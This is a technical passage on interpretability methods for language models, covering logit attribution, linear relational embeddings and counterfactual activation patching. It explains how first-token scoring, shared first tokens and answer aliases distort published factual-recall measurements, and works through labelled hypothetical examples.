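In the earlier country example, "United" had a probability of 0.25, "America" 0.15, "USA" 0.12 and "China" 0.30. Suppose the first three lead only to the United States, so M is 0.52. The table shows how much credit each of five hypothetical components gets under three scores.

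| Effect of the component | Logit of "United" | Log probability of "United" | Log of pooled probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises "United" by 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| Raises "America" by 1 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.14 |
| Raises "USA" by 1 | 0 | −0.12 | 0.11 |
| Raises "China" by 1 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Raises "United" by 1, lowers "America" by 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The component that promotes "America" helps the right answer, but it gets no credit under the first score and negative credit under the second, as if it were promoting a rival answer. The log probability of "United" overrates the component in the last row, ranking it as the most important of the five even though it mostly changes which name the model uses for the country.

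Pooled credits are slopes that describe only small changes, so they don't add up to log M, whereas logit credits add up exactly to the logit. Pooling also doesn't solve the problem of shared first tokens. For two answers A and B, the vocabulary averages cancel, and a component's credit for A over B is c · (ū(A) − ū(B)). If both answers can begin only with "John", ū(A) and ū(B) are the same vector and the credit is again zero.

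Attention heads favour some names for the same answer over others. Chughtai and colleagues applied individual heads of the model Pythia-2.8b to its internal representations of famous subjects, and listed the tokens each head promoted most. For Michael Jordan, one head's list includes "USA", "US" and "America" but not "United". For David Beckham, one head's list has both "soccer" and "football", while another's has only "soccer" of the two. The lists show only a few top tokens, so the heads may also have promoted the missing names to some extent. Still, a researcher who scored only "United" or "football" would understate how much these heads contribute to the answer.

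### Are published extraction measures exposed?

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that models recall facts by adding up several contributions. Some heads attend to the subject and promote facts about it, such as "basketball" for Michael Jordan, even when the prompt is about his country. Others attend to the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a range of sports. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs mostly promote answers of the right kind. The right answer scores highest because it gets support from both the subject and the relation.

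The choice of data prevents most of the distortion that shared first tokens could cause. The 106 prompts cover 10 relations, and the paper keeps answers whose first token mostly identifies them, leaving out those that begin with a single-character token. It also avoids synonyms such as "football" and "soccer". For universities, the prompt is "is a professor at the university of", so the next token has to be a distinguishing name such as "Cambridge".

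That wording strongly affects how much credit a component receives. On the prompt about Stephen Hawking, the most important relation head promotes "University" the most, and "Cambridge" ranks 23rd. If the prompt had stopped before "university" and the listed answer had been "University of Cambridge", this head would have received a lot of credit for supplying Hawking's employer when it had supplied only the kind of institution.

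The paper does less to guard against shared first tokens among the incorrect alternatives. For Alan Turing, "California Institute of Technology" ranks seventh, but after "the university of", the token "California" more naturally begins "University of California", so the rank probably belongs to a different institution. On a prompt about Michael Jordan's league, the paper ranks "United States" 7th and "USA" 24th as if they were separate facts. These cases affect how strong particular alternatives seem to be in the model, but not the credit for the correct answers.

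Shared first tokens affect Geva and colleagues' two measures differently. For the attributes rate, they read the 50 most probable tokens from the model's representation of the subject and calculated the fraction that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. The rate approaches 50% in the later layers. They removed common words and word fragments from the Wikipedia lists, so a piece like "Wash" shouldn't count. But a match shows only that a token is related to the subject, not which fact it belongs to. For Iron Man, GPT-2's top tokens include "Mark", which could be a person's name or the label of one of his suits. This ambiguity doesn't undermine the paper's claim that the representation contains much related information, but it means the measure can't show that the model has retrieved a particular person or place.

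The other measure, the extraction event, is a match between the token a layer promotes most and the model's prediction. It depends directly on the first token, so shared first tokens and split answers can both distort it.

The effect on the published rate is probably small. The queries came from CounterFact, which also supplied most of the factual relations used by Hernandez and colleagues. In their count with GPT-J's tokenizer, all the answers about company headquarters, occupations, product makers and landmarks' countries had different first tokens. The same measure would be much less reliable for questions about parents or universities.

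### Correct tokens that come from guesses

Even a token that identifies the answer doesn't show how the model arrived at it. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned where Lindgren was born, or it may have guessed from her Swedish-sounding name.

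They examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly, which researchers had often treated as examples of recall. To look for guesses based on names, they asked the model in which country or city the person's name is common. To look for guesses based on the wording, they replaced the subject with a word such as "He" or "It". They marked a prompt if the original answer was among the model's ten most probable tokens in either test.

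They marked 510 of the 1,209 prompts (42%): 335 for the wording, 155 for the name and 20 for both. One is "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of", which the model completes with "Italy". A mark shows only that a guess could have produced the answer, since the model might know Angeli's citizenship and also associate the name with Italy. Saynova and colleagues also found some guesses that the tests had missed.

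PrISM builds separate datasets for recall, guesses from cues such as a person's name, low-confidence guesses and ordinary text. The dataset for guesses from cues uses invented subjects. For example, "Hirashima Hideyoshi" is an invented person, so when GPT-2 XL answers "Japan" for the citizenship, it can't be recalling a fact.

Saynova and colleagues then repeated the extraction measurements of Geva and colleagues on each dataset. Extraction events also occurred for the invented subjects, mainly in the MLPs at the last position, at rates high enough that the graph's scale had to extend to 0.9 instead of 0.35. An extraction event is therefore evidence that a component promoted the predicted token, but not that it retrieved a fact. The measure can still help distinguish the two, because the pattern across layers differed from that of real recall.

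PrISM fixes a different problem, and shared first tokens can still affect its data. The Llama 2 tokenizer splits names into small pieces, so for these models PrISM accepts a prediction that matches the start of the listed answer. "Bed" therefore counts as exact recall of Bedford, the town where the band Don Broco formed. Among the guesses based on names, the prediction for an invented Korean person is "South", which Saynova and colleagues read as South Korea, although it could also be the start of South Africa.

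The two problems can occur together. In Korean names the surname comes first, and children usually have their father's surname. A model asked for the father of someone called Kim could produce the right first token by copying it from the question.

### Linear maps and faithfulness

A linear relational embedding is a simple formula that tries to reproduce how a model gets from a subject to an answer. Hernandez and colleagues take the model's internal vector s at the last token of the subject, in a middle layer, and predict the final vector from which the model reads the answer's first token. The formula is

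predicted final vector = βWs + b

The matrix W describes how the final vector changes when the subject's vector changes slightly. They calculate W by averaging these slopes over eight example subjects. The vector b is the part of the final vector that the slopes leave unexplained, averaged over the same examples. The averaged slopes were too shallow, so they multiply W by a constant β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J.

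Faithfulness is the fraction of subjects for which the formula and the full model have the same most probable token, so a formula can be perfectly faithful to a model that is wrong. Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts whose first token the model got right. Rohweder and colleagues repeated the measurements on OLMo-3-7B and also included the model's mistakes.

The formula can also be faithful without using the subject. Rohweder and colleagues rewrite it as the average final vector of the example subjects, which they call the anchor, plus a correction for the particular subject. If β is too small, the anchor dominates and the formula gives nearly the same answer for every subject. This lowers faithfulness in most relations, but not in one where the model itself usually produces the same first token.

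### The "University" case

OLMo-3-7B began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a formula that always produced "University" would agree with the model 59% of the time without using any information about the person. Rohweder and colleagues also measured a faithfulness of 59% for this relation.

The match doesn't prove that their formula always gave this answer, because it could have missed some of the 54 and matched the model on others. But their selection method made them more likely to keep a formula that always gave the same answer. They tried 36 combinations of layer and β and kept the one with the highest faithfulness on the same people they were scoring. Some combinations had a small β, so the candidates may have included a formula that nearly always gave "University", and they would have replaced it only with one that scored higher.

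Hernandez and colleagues reported a similar 64% for GPT-J. Their filter may have contributed, since it keeps everyone for whom "University" was an easy correct guess. However, they applied a formula for this relation to internal states about Bill Bradley, a senator who studied at Princeton, and reported that it picked up information specific to him. A formula that always produced "University" could not have done so, but this is only one example.

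A comparison with another readout also suggests that the score is inflated. The entity lens of Rohweder and colleagues is a linear readout built from the prompt "{} is known for", so it contains no information about the relation. They recorded how highly the lens ranked the model's answer to each question. Across 28 relations, better ranks went with higher faithfulness (rank correlation 0.74). For universities, the median rank was only about 24,000th, for which the fitted line predicts about 33% faithfulness. The measured value was 26 percentage points higher, the second-largest excess among the relations they ranked.

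The other two large excesses were for the gender of a name and the continent of a landmark, which have few possible answers. Rohweder and colleagues attribute all three excesses to the small number of options available to the formula. But the university relation has few likely answers only if the researcher looks at the first token alone.

### Why sharing doesn't always raise the score

Shared first tokens do not always inflate faithfulness. The relation between a person and their father has an even higher collapse rate than the university relation, yet the formula agreed with OLMo-3-7B only 7.5% of the time, 38 percentage points below what the lens predicted. The result for GPT-J was almost the same, at 7%.

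The difference is that the fathers who share a first name with another father are spread across many names. With GPT-J's tokenizer, the names of the 968 distinct fathers in the dataset begin with 400 different tokens. Probably no first name is common enough that always answering with it would often match the model. If one were, the search over layers and values of β would probably have found a formula that scored higher.

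Shared first tokens inflate faithfulness when one token dominates the model's answers, and the collapse rate doesn't measure this. A more useful comparison is the score of the best constant answer, which is the largest share of subjects with the same top token. For universities, this is 59%. A researcher can also calculate faithfulness separately for the 37 people whose answers began with something other than "University", because a formula that always outputs "University" would score zero on them.

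Rohweder and colleagues tested the anchor, the constant part of the formula, in four other relations. Without any information about the subject, the anchor gave the right playing position for 7 of 24 athletes and the right sport for 6. The complete formula got 19 positions and 22 sports right. The anchor gave the right capital for none of 22 countries, while the complete formula gave it for 12. In these relations, most of the formula's success depends on the subject.

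A dominant token can also distort conclusions about relations in general. In the two relations about presidents and years that Rohweder and colleagues tested, every answer began with a bare space. If they had not corrected for this, the correlation between faithfulness and the lens would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74, and the paper's main finding would have looked much weaker.

### Recommendations for future datasets

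Rohweder and colleagues recommend scoring complete answers and also checking that the model connects each subject's name with the intended person or thing. Scoring the complete answer wouldn't correct a mistake about the subject. Their advice comes from cases such as the actor Rolf Thommessen, for whom the lens's top token was "whistlebl". The model apparently associated his surname with a law firm known for its digital whistleblowing service.

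They base both recommendations on the failures they found and did not test either as a solution. Scoring complete answers is also hard with a linear relational embedding, because it predicts a single vector, from which a researcher reads a single token. Rohweder and colleagues note that this vector may contain no information about later tokens.

One partial solution is to move the shared opening into the prompt, as Chughtai and colleagues did with "the university of" and Rohweder and colleagues did with the space before a year. For universities, the new prompt would make the model choose between names such as Oxford and Cambridge, but it would no longer suit people who studied at Princeton. It also gives the model part of the answer, so the experiment would test whether the model can identify the university from the start of its name.

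## Counterfactual patching

Direct logit attribution adds up what each component contributes to the output. Counterfactual patching is a more direct test because the researcher replaces an internal state with one from a run on another prompt and observes how the answer changes.

### The three runs

Suppose a researcher wants to find where a model represents which president a question is about. The original prompt is "The third president of the United States was", and the model answers "Thomas Jefferson". The counterfactual prompt has "second" in place of "third", and the model answers "John Adams". The experiment then has three steps:

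1. In the original run, the model processes the original prompt and the researcher saves its activations, the vectors it computes at each layer and position.
2. In the counterfactual run, the model processes the counterfactual prompt and the researcher saves those activations too.
3. In the patched run, the model processes one of the prompts again, but the researcher replaces one activation with the saved activation from the other prompt. The later layers then work from the replacement.

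Repeating the third step for every layer and position shows where a replacement changes the answer. The two prompts usually need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

Causal tracing uses random noise instead of a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL and found that the highest effect was two to five times as large with noise. They recommend a second prompt where possible, because noise gives the model inputs unlike its training data. A second prompt also has its own answer, which the researcher can compare with the original answer.

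### The normalised effect

The comparison starts from a margin, M, which measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the counterfactual one. With first-token scoring, M is the logit difference, here the logit of "Thomas" minus the logit of "John". The normalised effect is

R = (M_patched − M_counterfactual) / (M_original − M_counterfactual)

The denominator is the gap between the two unpatched runs. Most studies copy an activation from the original run into the counterfactual run, so R is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the preference for the original answer.

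Other studies, such as *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), copy a counterfactual activation into the original run. This reverses the scale of R, so 1 means that the patch did nothing and 0 means that the model switched completely to the counterfactual preference. The worked examples below use this direction because they test whether a patch produced the counterfactual answer.

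Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer, partly because probability can hide components that work against that answer. One attention head in GPT-2 small lowers the score of the correct name in a simple sentence task. In the counterfactual run, that name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The head's effect was −0.022, too small to meet their detection threshold, but they did detect the head using the logit difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) adds that raising a logit by 2 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

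The logit difference also cancels the effect of any component that raises the logits of all names equally. This is useful when the researcher wants to know which components raise one name's logit more than another's.

### Three wrong results

The table shows three invented experiments in which a researcher copies a counterfactual activation into the original run and scores only first tokens.

| Original answer | Counterfactual answer | Patched model writes | M original | M counterfactual | M patched | R |
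|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Adams | John Tyler | John Tyler | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |
| Thomas Jefferson | John Adams | John Tyler | 4 | −4 | −3 | 0.125 |
| China | United States | America | 5 | −3 | 4 | 0.875 |

In the experiment with Adams and Tyler, the patch works perfectly, but M is the logit of "John" minus itself in every run, so R is 0/0, which is undefined. Some programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar et al., 2026) does this in a study of verb endings, but applies the formula only to pairs whose final tokens differ. Without that restriction, the constant would turn 0/0 into 0, which a researcher would read as a complete switch in one direction of patching and as no effect in the other, whatever the patch had done.

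Averaging can also hide the problem. Gidi and colleagues average the margins over all examples before dividing, so a pair that shares a first token adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator, and the result describes only the other pairs. If a researcher instead averages the raw change in M, pairs that share a first token pull the average towards zero. If 20 of 100 pairs share a first token, the average is a fifth lower than it would be for the other 80.

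In the experiment with Jefferson and Adams, the patch makes the model write "John Tyler", a third answer. "John" now leads "Thomas" by 3, so R is (−3 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.125. The patch has closed 87.5% of the gap, so the researcher records a success. But the copied activation may have carried only a first name, not the identity of the second president.

In the last experiment, the original question asks which country has Beijing as its capital, and the counterfactual question asks about Washington. After the patch, "America" has a logit of 15, "China" 12 and "United" 8. The model answers the counterfactual question correctly, but M is only the logit of "China" minus that of "United", which is 4. R is 7/8, so the patch seems to have closed just an eighth of the gap.

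Pooling corrects this result. The researcher replaces the logit of "United" with the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits in the country's first-token set. This value is about 15, so the patched margin becomes 12 − 15, or −3. If "United" had nearly all of the country's probability in the two unpatched runs, their margins stay the same and R is 0, which indicates a complete switch.

A margin can also change without changing the model's answer. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, studied models in which each layer sends a token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In a Qwen3 model, they added noise to the subject and then restored one expert's contribution. This raised the margin between the right answer and a chosen rival by 0.463 on average, mostly by raising the right answer's logit.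 However, the right answer did not become the most probable token in any of the 128 test cases.

### Choosing answers that start differently

Researchers can avoid these errors by choosing suitable answers in advance. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Zhang and Nanda note that all the names in these sentences are single tokens. Different names therefore have different first tokens. The right name also appears in the prompt, so aliases are not a concern, but the model can copy the name instead of recalling a fact.

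For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts with distinct answers, such as Paris and Rome. Distinct answers can still share a first token, but any pair that did would have a logit difference of 0. The average logit difference for GPT-2 XL was 6.85, so probably few pairs shared a first token.

Lu and colleagues required the right answer and its rival to be single tokens, with a margin of at least 1 between them before noise was added. The margin rule alone would remove every pair with a shared first token. Neither rule prevents a third answer from sharing a first token with one of the two. For the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the right answer is "Virginia", but "Virginia Beach" starts with the same token. The rules don't deal with aliases either.

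Gidi and colleagues used a less restrictive filter. They kept verbs whose two forms differ only in the final token, and put the shared beginning in the prompt. For example, if a tokenizer splits the Spanish forms "hablo" and "hablas" into "habl" plus an ending, the prompt ends with "habl" and the model predicts the ending. The token they score is both the branching token and the last one, so no later token can change the result.

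They also measured the rise in the right token's logit, which is defined even when both prompts have the same answer. In those cases, they say, it shows support for that form in its context, not a contrast between forms. Applied to Adams and Tyler, it would show how a patch affects the logit of "John", which would not distinguish the two presidents.

### Synonyms and overlapping tokens

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model represents a concept separately from its language. They patched between prompts that asked the model to translate different words into different languages, and they dealt with both aliases and shared first tokens.

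For each concept, they took every expression listed in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, and added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin one. The French tokens for a shop, for example, cover "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique". This pooled first-token probability gives a patch full credit whichever synonym the model produces. They skipped any pair of concepts whose token sets overlapped, which rules out the 0/0 case.

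Their check doesn't cover concepts outside the pair. The starting tokens of the German "Katze" (cat) include "Kat", which could also begin "Katalog" (catalogue). If a patch made the model write "Katalog", the probability on "Kat" would count towards the concept "cat". This risk is small when the prompt asks for the translation of a specific word, but a patch can disturb the model's information about which word to translate.

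The rule also applies to a concept's names in different languages, so it would exclude "banana", which is the same word in English and Italian. Dumas and colleagues drew their concepts from a list of 200 words, but the 200 pairs in their first experiment contain only 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts. Random pairs from the full list would contain about 127 of each. They don't explain the difference, but a rule that removes concepts with similar names across languages may be part of the reason.

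### Putting the options in the prompt

Li, Guo and colleagues put answer options in the prompt so that competing answers start with different tokens. With lettered options, for instance, John Adams could be "A" and John Tyler "B", and alternative names for the answers no longer matter.

The drawback is that the model can now recognize the answer instead of recalling it. Lettered options also add the step of matching the answer to its letter, which *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) examines in two models. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the chosen option from the models' internal states. Just after the last option, the classifiers could identify the winning option's position. When the letters were shuffled, they could still identify its position at that point, but not its letter. Close to the answer, they could identify the letter but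 not the position.

The models seem to pick an option before attaching its letter. A patch at the last position may therefore carry the letter "B" rather than the answer "John Tyler". In that case, if the receiving prompt lists its options in a different order, the model will give whichever answer is labelled "B" there. An experiment meant to locate a recalled fact could instead locate the step that matches options to letters.

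### Complete-answer margins

Scoring complete answers avoids changing the prompt. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, did this for two models that read values from bar charts. M is the logarithm of the original answer's full-answer probability minus that of the counterfactual answer, and R keeps the same formula. The shared beginning cancels out, as it does in the odds of Adams against Tyler, which leaves the branching token and whatever follows it:

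M = log P(Adams | John) − log P(Tyler | John)

If both answers end at the branching token, M is an ordinary logit difference read at a later position, because the two answers' tokens there belong to the same next-token distribution. Any later tokens follow different text, so the researcher needs their log probabilities.

The pair that gave 0/0 now has a usable result. The table shows invented probabilities for the surname when the text already includes "John".

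| Run | Adams | Tyler | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 |
| Counterfactual | 0.10 | 0.80 | −2.08 |
| Patched | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.69 |

R is (−0.69 + 2.08)/(2.89 + 2.08), or 0.28, so the patch closed 72% of the gap.

Niu and colleagues needed this method because their answers were numbers. In some charts, they changed a bar's height by one axis step, which was 5 or 10. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, 22 and 27 share a first token, but 27 and 32 do not. With steps of 5, about half of the changes between two-digit values would therefore give 0/0 under first-token scoring.

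Complete answers made it possible to compare different parts of a bar on the same pairs of charts by copying original activations into the counterfactual run. In Qwen2.5-VL, copying activations for the region around the changed top of the bar restored 0.78 of the original preference on average, compared with 0.33 for the unchanged body. In InternVL3.5, the figures were 0.94 and 0.49.

They also checked that no denominator was smaller than a millionth. This rules out 0/0 but not inflated values, since a denominator of 0.01 would turn a change of 0.5 in the margin into an R of 50. They got more protection by keeping only pairs where both models answered both versions correctly and the answers differed. On these pairs, each model will usually have a clearly positive margin in one run and a clearly negative one in the other.

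A complete-answer margin doesn't fully solve the problem of a third answer. In the experiment where the patch produced John Tyler instead of John Adams, suppose that "Adams" has a probability of 0.05 after "John" in the patched run, and that the other surnames in the margins have probabilities close to 1. The patched margin rises from −3 to about 0, and R from 0.125 to 0.5. The researcher now sees half a switch instead of an almost complete one, but has to let the patched model write its answer to find out that it is Tyler. The margin also doesn't account for aliases unless the researcher adds up the full-answer probabilities of each country's names before taking the logarithm.

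### The cost of supplying the beginning

To score "Tyler", the researcher has to supply "John", even if the patched model would not have written it. Suppose the patch also lowers the probability of "John" to 0.02 and raises "Thomas" to 0.90. After "John", the probability of "Tyler" can stay at 0.60 and that of the other surname at 0.30, so R is still 0.28. But the patched model would name John Tyler only about 1% of the time (0.02 × 0.60). A researcher can detect this by reporting the probability of the shared beginning next to R.

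*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes two ways to measure a patch's effect over several tokens. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Next-token patching supplies the correct earlier tokens and adds up the divergence at each step. Joint-token patching averages over the beginnings that the unpatched model would produce, so rare beginnings get little weight, but it is hard to compute for long answers.

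Either version could detect a switch from Adams to Tyler, because the distribution after "John" changes. But the divergence doesn't show which answer became more likely. It also rises if the patch only makes the model write "America" instead of "United States", which is the same answer.

### What a patch at the last position can reach

Many experiments patch the last position of the prompt, because the model predicts the first token of the answer there. It predicts the surname at the next position, where the input token is "John". The patched activation can affect that prediction only through attention in the layers above the patch.

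The final layer has no layers above it, so patching its output can completely change the first token but, with "John" supplied, has no effect on the surname. The complete-answer margin between John Adams and John Tyler would not change, even if the copied activation came from a run that predicted the other president with certainty.

A patch in an earlier layer can affect the surname, but the later position can also get information directly from "second" or "tenth" in the unpatched part of the prompt. A weak effect could therefore mean either that the copied activation contained no information about the surname or that the model took that information from the original words instead.

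One way around this is to patch the words that carry the information, because every later position can attend to them. When Dumas and colleagues moved from single words to whole definitions, they patched the last token of the concept's name at all layers and then let the model write. Judged by similarity to dictionary definitions, the results were as good as or better than those the model wrote when asked directly, so the patch evidently influenced much more than the first token.

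*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) argues that patching a single fixed position is not enough when a model reasons over many tokens. It instead patches many positions, which takes about 30 seconds per position on a single graphics processor. This would add less computing time in factual recall, because names are much shorter than chains of reasoning.

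### What filtering does to the sample

Filters make R easier to interpret but change which facts the experiment covers. Lu and colleagues went through 390 CounterFact records for Qwen3 and 581 for Mixtral to collect 256 usable facts per model, keeping 66% and 44%. They don't report how many records failed because of tokenization and how many because of the margin rules.

The two models' cases also covered different facts. Mixtral's cases included 28 questions about which country something is in and 26 about a person's native language, while Qwen3's included 21 and 16. Lu and colleagues therefore treat their results as two case studies, not as a controlled comparison of the models.

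Gidi and colleagues started with 34 languages and had 29 left after removing verbs that failed the tokenization rule or that the model got wrong. Niu and colleagues lost few pairs for most changes to a chart, but when the axis scale changed, Qwen2.5-VL answered both versions correctly in only 72% of pairs. Their results for that change therefore leave out the cases that were hardest for the model.

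Filtering for single-token answers removes an especially large share of questions in factual recall. Only about a tenth of the questions that Sok and colleagues examined would remain. Common names are the most likely to be single tokens, so the remaining facts are mostly about well-known people and places. A model may recall those facts differently from rare ones.

Requiring only that the two answers have different first tokens removes far fewer pairs than requiring each answer to be a single token. Among the 69 universities in the LRE dataset, about 17% of possible pairs share a first token, so requiring different first tokens would keep about 83%. A single-token rule would remove nearly every university, because few have a full name that short. Requiring different first tokens still excludes every comparison between two names that begin with "University", and it doesn't prevent a third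 university from being mistaken for one of the pair when they share a first token.

### Does the metric change the conclusion?

First-token scoring is still common in patching. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses the first token of multi-token answers, although when a task has a set of correct answers, it adds up their probabilities. *Reason to Rote* (2025) defends focusing on the first token by citing earlier work in which models predicted the first tokens of names about as accurately as the full names.

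Similar accuracy in ordinary runs only weakly supports using the first token in patched runs. A patch mixes states from two prompts, and the model may then combine the first name from one with information from the other. In Ruscio and Thompson's experiment, 12% to 24% of the answers that began correctly were wrong even without a patch.

A short search found no study that scores the same factual-recall patches by both first tokens and complete answers. The closest is *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which scores its patches by both logit difference and how often the model's prediction flips. Both measures use only the next token.

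Comparisons between first-token measures suggest that the choice of measure can affect the conclusion. Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 XL at each word of the subject. The total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. A researcher using probability would have much stronger evidence that the last token is special than one using logit difference.

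When two answers have different first tokens and both margins use log probabilities, the complete-answer margin equals the first-token margin plus the log probabilities of the original answer's later tokens, minus those of the counterfactual answer's later tokens. If the rest of each answer is almost certain after its first token, these added terms are close to zero and the two margins nearly agree. Sok and colleagues found that entropy usually drops sharply after the first token, so the margins plausibly agree closely for many pairs in unpatched runs.

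Nobody appears to have measured whether that drop persists after patching. A direct test would compute R from both the first-token margin and the complete-answer margin for the same patches, and also have the patched model generate its answer. Pairs with different first tokens would show how often the two scores disagree, and the generated answers would show which score was right. Pairs with the same first token would need separate treatment, because R can be computed for them only from the complete-answer margin.
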